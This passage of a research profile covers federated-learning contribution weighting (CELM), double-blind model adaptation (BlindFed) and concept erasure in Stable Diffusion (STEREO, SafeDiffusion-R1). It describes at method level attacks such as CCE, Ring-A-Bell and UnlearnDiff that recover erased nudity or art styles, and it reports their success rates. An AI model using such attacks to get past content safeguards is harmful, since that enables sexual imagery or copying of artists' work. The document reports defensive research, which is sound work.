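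The other method, CELM, identifies which categories each participant's model has learned. In *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning*, Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues (2026) start with an image of random noise and adjust it over 200 steps to maximize the model's score for one category. A model trained on many examples of that category should reach a high score. The server subtracts a baseline from each score, sets negative results to zero, and divides each category's total among the participants. A participant's weight is its average share across categories.

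For example, suppose hospitals A and B each score 8 on a common disease and 0 on a rare one, while hospital C scores 0 and 5. A and B each get half of the weight for the common disease, and C gets all of the weight for the rare one. The final weights are 25%, 25% and 50%, so C counts the most even though its raw score is the lowest. The server calculates weights only during the first 5% of training rounds, because the participants' models later become too similar to tell apart.

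In a CIFAR-10 test where some participants held rare categories, accuracy on those categories was 61.2% with CELM, 40.0% with equal weights, and zero with a method that rewards similarity to the average. On skin images divided by original source, CELM reached 70.2%, compared with 62.6% for the next best method. CELM also separated useful participants from those that contributed nothing, although ShapFed, an earlier method from Nandakumar's group, raised fewer false alarms on CIFAR-10.

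These tests involved only five or six participants, and Ukaye and colleagues assume that none tries to sabotage the training. A dishonest participant could presumably increase its own weight by inflating its model's scores. The method also weakens privacy, because the server can roughly reconstruct how many examples of each category a participant holds. If the participant is a hospital, those counts could reveal which diseases it treats.

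### Hiding the model as well as the data

Federated learning normally gives every participant a copy of the model, which the company that owns it may not want to share. *A Framework for Double-Blind Federated Adaptation of Foundation Models* (Tastan and Nandakumar, 2025) presents BlindFed, a system designed to adapt a foundation model (a large model trained for general use) to a new task without showing the model to the data owners or the data to the company.

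The company first replaces the functions that encryption cannot handle with polynomials, as PolyKervNets did, and retrains the altered model on public images to imitate the original. Each data owner then sends encrypted images, which the company runs through the model one block at a time. After each block, the owner decrypts the result, re-encrypts it and sends it back for the next block. Re-encrypting removes the noise without bootstrapping. The owner uses the decrypted results to train a small add-on network, and a secure protocol averages the owners' add-ons without revealing any individual one.

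The decrypted results create a new risk, because an owner who sees a block's inputs and outputs could work out its parameters. The company therefore shuffles the images in each batch and withholds the results of some blocks, so that the owner never sees results from two consecutive blocks. Tastan and Nandakumar say the model's privacy still needs more rigorous guarantees.

They compared BlindFed with training only a final layer, which also keeps both secrets, and with LoRA, a common way to adapt large models that does not. The accuracies below are for five data owners, with both of BlindFed's safeguards in place:

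| Images | Final layer only | BlindFed | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 94.3% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 74.1% | 77.9% | 85.7% |
| House numbers | 57.3% | 92.6% | 97.1% |
| Skin lesions | 58.6% | 68.3% | 68.4% |

BlindFed helps most on images unlike the everyday photographs the model originally learned from, but it requires sending a lot of data. Each encrypted result takes 17.33 megabytes, and the tested model produces one per image for each of its 12 blocks, so sending the results for 1,000 images takes about 208 gigabytes. The model itself takes up only 0.34 gigabytes. The comparison becomes more favourable to BlindFed with much larger models and small datasets.

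BlindFed also assumes that everyone follows the protocol, and Tastan and Nandakumar leave malicious participants to future work. Their earlier defences would be hard to add because DOS has to compare individual updates and CELM has to probe individual models, and BlindFed's secure averaging hides both from the server.

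## Safer image generators and his stated views on AI safety

### How a prompt steers an image

Nandakumar's work on encryption and federated learning protects data and models. His work on image generators aims to stop people from using them to make sexual or violent images or to copy an artist's work. Text-to-image models can do this because their developers train them on huge collections of internet images that include such material.

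Most of these models are diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. Stable Diffusion, the publicly available model that Nandakumar's group uses, starts with a compressed image made of random noise. At each of about 50 steps, a network predicts the noise and removes some of it. A decoder then turns the result into a picture.

The prompt influences every step. A text encoder converts its words into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the network uses these to work out what belongs in each part of the image. To strengthen the effect, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, then exaggerates the difference:

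guided prediction = ε(no prompt) + *s* × [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)]

Here ε is the predicted noise and *s* is the guidance scale. Suppose the network predicts 0.20 for one value without the prompt and 0.30 with it. With a scale of 7.5, the guided prediction is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95.

Developers can remove harmful images from the training data, but they have to retrain the model for every new concept. They can also check finished images, but someone with their own copy of the model can skip the check. Concept erasure instead changes the trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content. One early method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), reverses the guidance a prompt normally gives, so that the word "church" pushes the model's predictions away from churches.

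However, most possible embeddings correspond to no word, and some of these can still produce images of a church after the word "church" has been erased. In MBZUAI's *A two-stage approach for making AI image generators safer* (2025), Nandakumar says that "many other embeddings in the text space" can produce inappropriate images after an erasure. Adding synonyms to the training does not solve this. In *STEREO*, Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) erased "church" along with its synonyms, and an attack still made the model generate churches.

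Some attacks, such as Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiff, change the wording of the prompt. A stronger one, Circumventing Concept Erasure (CCE), supplies an embedding directly instead of words, which allows far more possible inputs. CCE requires a copy of the model, but anyone can download Stable Diffusion.

### How STEREO works

The team presented STEREO at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2025. It first finds the remaining ways to make an image generator produce a concept, then erases them together. Its name comes from the initials of the two stages, "Search Thoroughly Enough" and "Robustly Erase Once".

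In the first stage, STEREO erases the concept from a copy of the model and searches for an embedding that brings it back. It then erases that embedding too and searches again. Each round makes the model harder to attack but also worsens the other images it generates. Earlier methods that train against attacks keep the model produced by such rounds, while STEREO discards it and keeps only the embeddings it found.

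The second stage goes back to the original, undamaged model and erases the concept once. To protect harmless content, it uses anchor prompts, which place the unwanted concept in an ordinary setting. To erase parachutes, for example, an anchor might be "parachute in the sky". Leaving out a rescaling step, the network learns to make this prediction whenever it receives the unwanted word or one of the embeddings from the first stage:

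new prediction = ε(no prompt) + Δ(anchor) − average Δ(unwanted)

Δ is the change that a prompt or embedding makes to the original model's prediction. In an idealized case, the anchor adds one unit of parachute and one unit of sky, while each unwanted embedding adds one unit of parachute. Subtracting the unwanted change from the anchor's change leaves one unit of sky and no parachute. Srivatsan and colleagues had GPT-4 write 200 anchors for each concept so that the model would keep a variety of backgrounds. They averaged the unwanted changes to keep them from outweighing the anchor.

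### Results and costs

The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that make the model produce the erased content. Srivatsan and colleagues erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested the resulting model with 95 prompts that tend to produce nudity. The table compares STEREO with ESD and with three methods designed to resist attacks. FID measures how much generated images, as a group, differ from real ones, so lower is better.

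| Method | No attack | UnlearnDiff | Ring-A-Bell | CCE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.73% | 90.27% | 90.52% | 94.73% | 14.13 |
| ESD | 3.15% | 43.15% | 35.79% | 86.31% | 14.49 |
| RACE | 3.15% | 30.68% | 11.57% | 83.15% | 20.28 |
| RECE | 4.21% | 53.08% | 9.47% | 46.31% | 14.90 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.05% | 3.40% | 0.00% | 66.31% | 15.84 |
| STEREO | 1.05% | 4.21% | 2.10% | 4.21% | 15.70 |

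AdvUnlearn did slightly better than STEREO on the two text-based attacks, though on Ring-A-Bell the difference was only two images out of 95. Under CCE, AdvUnlearn failed on about two thirds of the prompts and STEREO on only four. This is probably partly because STEREO's first stage searches among embeddings, as CCE does, though the team used different example images for training and testing.

STEREO was less thorough with artistic style. After it erased Van Gogh's style, CCE recovered the style in 17.0% of 500 images. The next best method, AdvUnlearn, had a rate of 51.8%, and RACE's rate was 95.6%, worse than the original model's 68.0%. For the tench, a freshwater fish, the rate was 9.78% with STEREO and above 90% with every other method in the comparison.

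Image quality suffered somewhat. Averaged over the three concepts, FID, for which lower is better, rose by 1.99, from 14.13 to about 16.1. The CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell by 0.81, from 31.33 to about 30.5. MBZUAI's article assigns each change to the other metric. For Van Gogh, STEREO had the worst FID of the five erasure methods tested.

To find out what each part contributed, Srivatsan and colleagues tested the first stage alone and then replaced the second stage with older erasure methods, ESD and Ablating Concepts (AC). All of these versions erase nudity:

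| Version | ASR under CCE | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, after one round | 89.47% | 13.37 | 30.98 |
| First stage, after all rounds | 54.73% | 50.32 | 22.76 |
| Embeddings found, erased with ESD | 35.78% | 38.06 | 26.25 |
| Embeddings found, erased with AC | 86.31% | 19.85 | 29.93 |
| Full STEREO | 4.21% | 15.70 | 30.23 |

(The paper's version of this table gives STEREO's FID as 15.07, but two others give 15.70.) ESD only pushes the model away from the concept and does nothing to protect its other images. AC redirects each unwanted prompt to a fixed replacement, which preserves quality better but leaves the concept easy to recover. STEREO's second stage needs both the anchors and the embeddings from the search. With anchors alone, ASR under CCE was 46.31%. Adding one embedding reduced it to 8.42% and adding a second reduced it to 4.21%, while FID rose from 11.58 to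 13.09 and then 15.70.

Srivatsan and colleagues acknowledge that STEREO may struggle to erase several concepts at once without losing robustness. STEREO also takes more computing time than methods that calculate the edit directly, because it searches repeatedly. *SuMa* (2025) presents another erasure method, which needs as much time and memory as STEREO and takes one and a half times longer than other methods.

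### Later tests by other researchers

Developers of competing methods have since tested STEREO against their own. They mostly confirmed that it resists CCE, but some found weaker protection against text-based attacks or more damage to harmless images.

*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) reports that the CCE attack succeeded against STEREO 5.43% of the time for nudity and 16.89% for Van Gogh, close to the original results. With garbage trucks erased, it succeeded 9.76% of the time against STEREO and more than 91% against seven older methods. The paper's own method, PARSE, had rates of 3.41%, 6.02% and 8.58% on the three concepts. PARSE compares how words steer image generation and removes the directions linked to the unwanted concept, except where harmless words share them. Its FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, stayed between 14.24 and 14.42, compared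 with 14.23 for the original model and more than 16 for STEREO on every concept. A model can therefore resist attacks strongly without losing as much image quality as it does with STEREO.

The text-based attacks were more successful when Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested 142 nudity prompts in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, counting any body part that the detector flagged. STEREO's ASR was 30.99% under UnlearnDiff, 29.58% under a similar attack called Prompting4Debugging, and 7.75% under Ring-A-Bell. AdvUnlearn did better on the first two, and Yin and colleagues' own method, S-GRACE, did better on all three. But they left CCE out of the comparison and acknowledge that S-GRACE remains vulnerable to it. For Van Gogh, none of the three attacks succeeded against STEREO.

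The most serious criticism of STEREO is that it also impairs the model's ability to generate harmless content. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) compare methods on ten objects and three artists' styles. They erased one of these 13 concepts and then prompted the model for the others. After erasure with STEREO, a classifier recognized the requested concept in only 52.8% of images, compared with 81.1% for their own method, HiRM-S. However, STEREO was harder to attack. Two attacks that interfere with the generation process recovered the erased concept in 3.2% and 1.1% of images, compared with 9.4% and 7.0% for HiRM-S.

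Lee and colleagues took STEREO's figures from *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) rather than running it themselves. That paper distinguishes steering a model around a concept from destroying its ability to depict it. Steering presumably does less damage but leaves more for an attacker to recover. The comparison does not cover nudity. It also gives no score for the unedited model, so it does not show how much of the missing accuracy STEREO caused.

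Two papers from late 2026 reach different conclusions about how well STEREO preserves image quality. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that STEREO is generally more robust than other methods but significantly damages related content that it should preserve. The paper also suggests adding STEREO's search stage to other erasure methods. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), STEREO scored 96.33% for erasure, while the CLIP score fell only from 25.75 to 24.74. The CLIP score measures how well images match their prompts overall, so it can miss damage to particular concepts.

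### SafeDiffusion-R1

Nandakumar's group took a different approach in May 2026. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates images, receives a score for each and learns to produce more of those that score well. The group wanted to avoid two common requirements: a collection of paired safe and unsafe images, and a specially trained safety classifier.

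The scores come from an existing model that converts both images and text into embeddings, so that an image and a matching description get similar ones. Kumar and colleagues averaged the embeddings of five safe phrases, such as "appropriate image", and of three unsafe phrases. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is the safety direction **v**:

**v** = (mean safe − mean unsafe) / ‖mean safe − mean unsafe‖

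A prompt whose embedding **z** points away from **v** counts as unsafe. The image generator still receives that prompt unchanged, but the software shifts the embedding before scoring the images:

**z**′ = (**z** + α**v**) / ‖**z** + α**v**‖

The steering strength α is 0.5. The reward is the dot product of the image's embedding and **z**′, calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. For safe prompts, the software uses the original **z**.

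Suppose, as an invented example with two-number embeddings, that **v** is (1, 0) and an unsafe prompt is (−0.6, 0.8). Adding half of **v** gives (−0.1, 0.8), which becomes about (−0.12, 0.99) after rescaling. The shift reverses the ranking of these two images:

| Image | Embedding | Ordinary reward | Steered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, exactly as requested | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.87 |
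| Same scene with clothes | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The model generates a group of 16 images for each prompt, and the software converts each reward *r* into an advantage:

*A* = (*r* − group mean) / (group standard deviation + δ)

The tiny number δ prevents division by zero. If four images had rewards of 0.87, 0.87, 0.99 and 0.99, their advantages would be about −1, −1, 1 and 1. Training makes the steps that led to positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Without this conversion, unsafe prompts would dominate the training because their rewards are very different from those of harmless prompts.

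The team trained the model on about 1,900 nudity prompts and more than 7,100 harmless ones. They tested it on I2P, a standard set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. In the abstract, Kumar and colleagues report that inappropriate content fell from 48.9% to 18.07% and nudity detections from 646 to 15. Those results come from two different versions, and neither achieved both:

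| Version | Nudity detections | Inappropriate images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 646 | 48.9% | 37.35 |
| Safe and unsafe phrases | 31 | 18.07% | 52.28 |
| Unsafe phrases only | 15 | 33.43% | 48.50 |

The first version looks more useful because it produced far fewer inappropriate images overall, with only 16 more nudity detections. The detector counts body parts, including feet, bellies and armpits, which accounted for more than half of the original 646 detections and 27 of the remaining 31.

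On GenEval, a test of whether images contain the right objects, colours and positions, accuracy rose from 42.08% to 47.83%. Part of this gain probably comes from the harmless training prompts, which resemble the test. Training on nudity prompts alone raised accuracy only to 44.12%. FID became much worse, which Kumar and colleagues attribute mainly to training on generated images instead of photographs.

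SafeDiffusion-R1 was not tested against the attacks used on STEREO. Good results on ordinary prompts are weak evidence of how well it would resist them. ESD, for example, let through 3.15% of nudity prompts without an attack but 86.31% under the CCE attack.

### His stated views on AI safety

Nandakumar's comments in MBZUAI's 2025 article are about the misuse of image generators. He does not discuss catastrophic risk, alignment or regulation there.

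He argues that outsiders need to test safety claims. "We can't simply go by the safety claims of developers," he told MBZUAI. STEREO's results support him, since RACE, RECE and AdvUnlearn were all supposed to resist attacks, but the CCE attack succeeded against each of them in at least 46% of attempts to generate nudity. His own work needs outside testing too, as Yin and colleagues found a much higher success rate for text-based attacks on STEREO than his team had reported, although they used different prompts.

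He also thinks that current measures of image quality, FID in particular, miss subtle damage. If developers erase churches from a model and then ask it for a temple, it still draws one, but the temple looks different from the one it would have drawn before. Lee and colleagues' comparison suggests that the CLIP score has a similar weakness. On unrelated concepts, STEREO and HiRM-S had similar CLIP scores (29.0 and 31.0), but their accuracy differed by 28 percentage points. In the SafeDiffusion-R1 paper, he and his co-authors criticize FID again while explaining their own model's poor score. The criticism is reasonable, but the poor score could still reflect real damage to the images.

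His third point is that violence and hate speech are much harder to erase than parachutes or churches, because they are broad and complex. In 2025 his team was working on a version of STEREO that could erase several concepts more efficiently. Yin and colleagues' tests of S-GRACE also suggest that broad concepts are harder to erase: UnlearnDiff succeeded in 12.68% of attempts for nudity, 37.62% for violence and 73.47% for illegal activity. SafeDiffusion-R1 reduced the share of inappropriate images in I2P's violence category from 46.3% to 17.33%, even though its unsafe training prompts were about nudity. About one in six images was still inappropriate, even without a deliberate attack.
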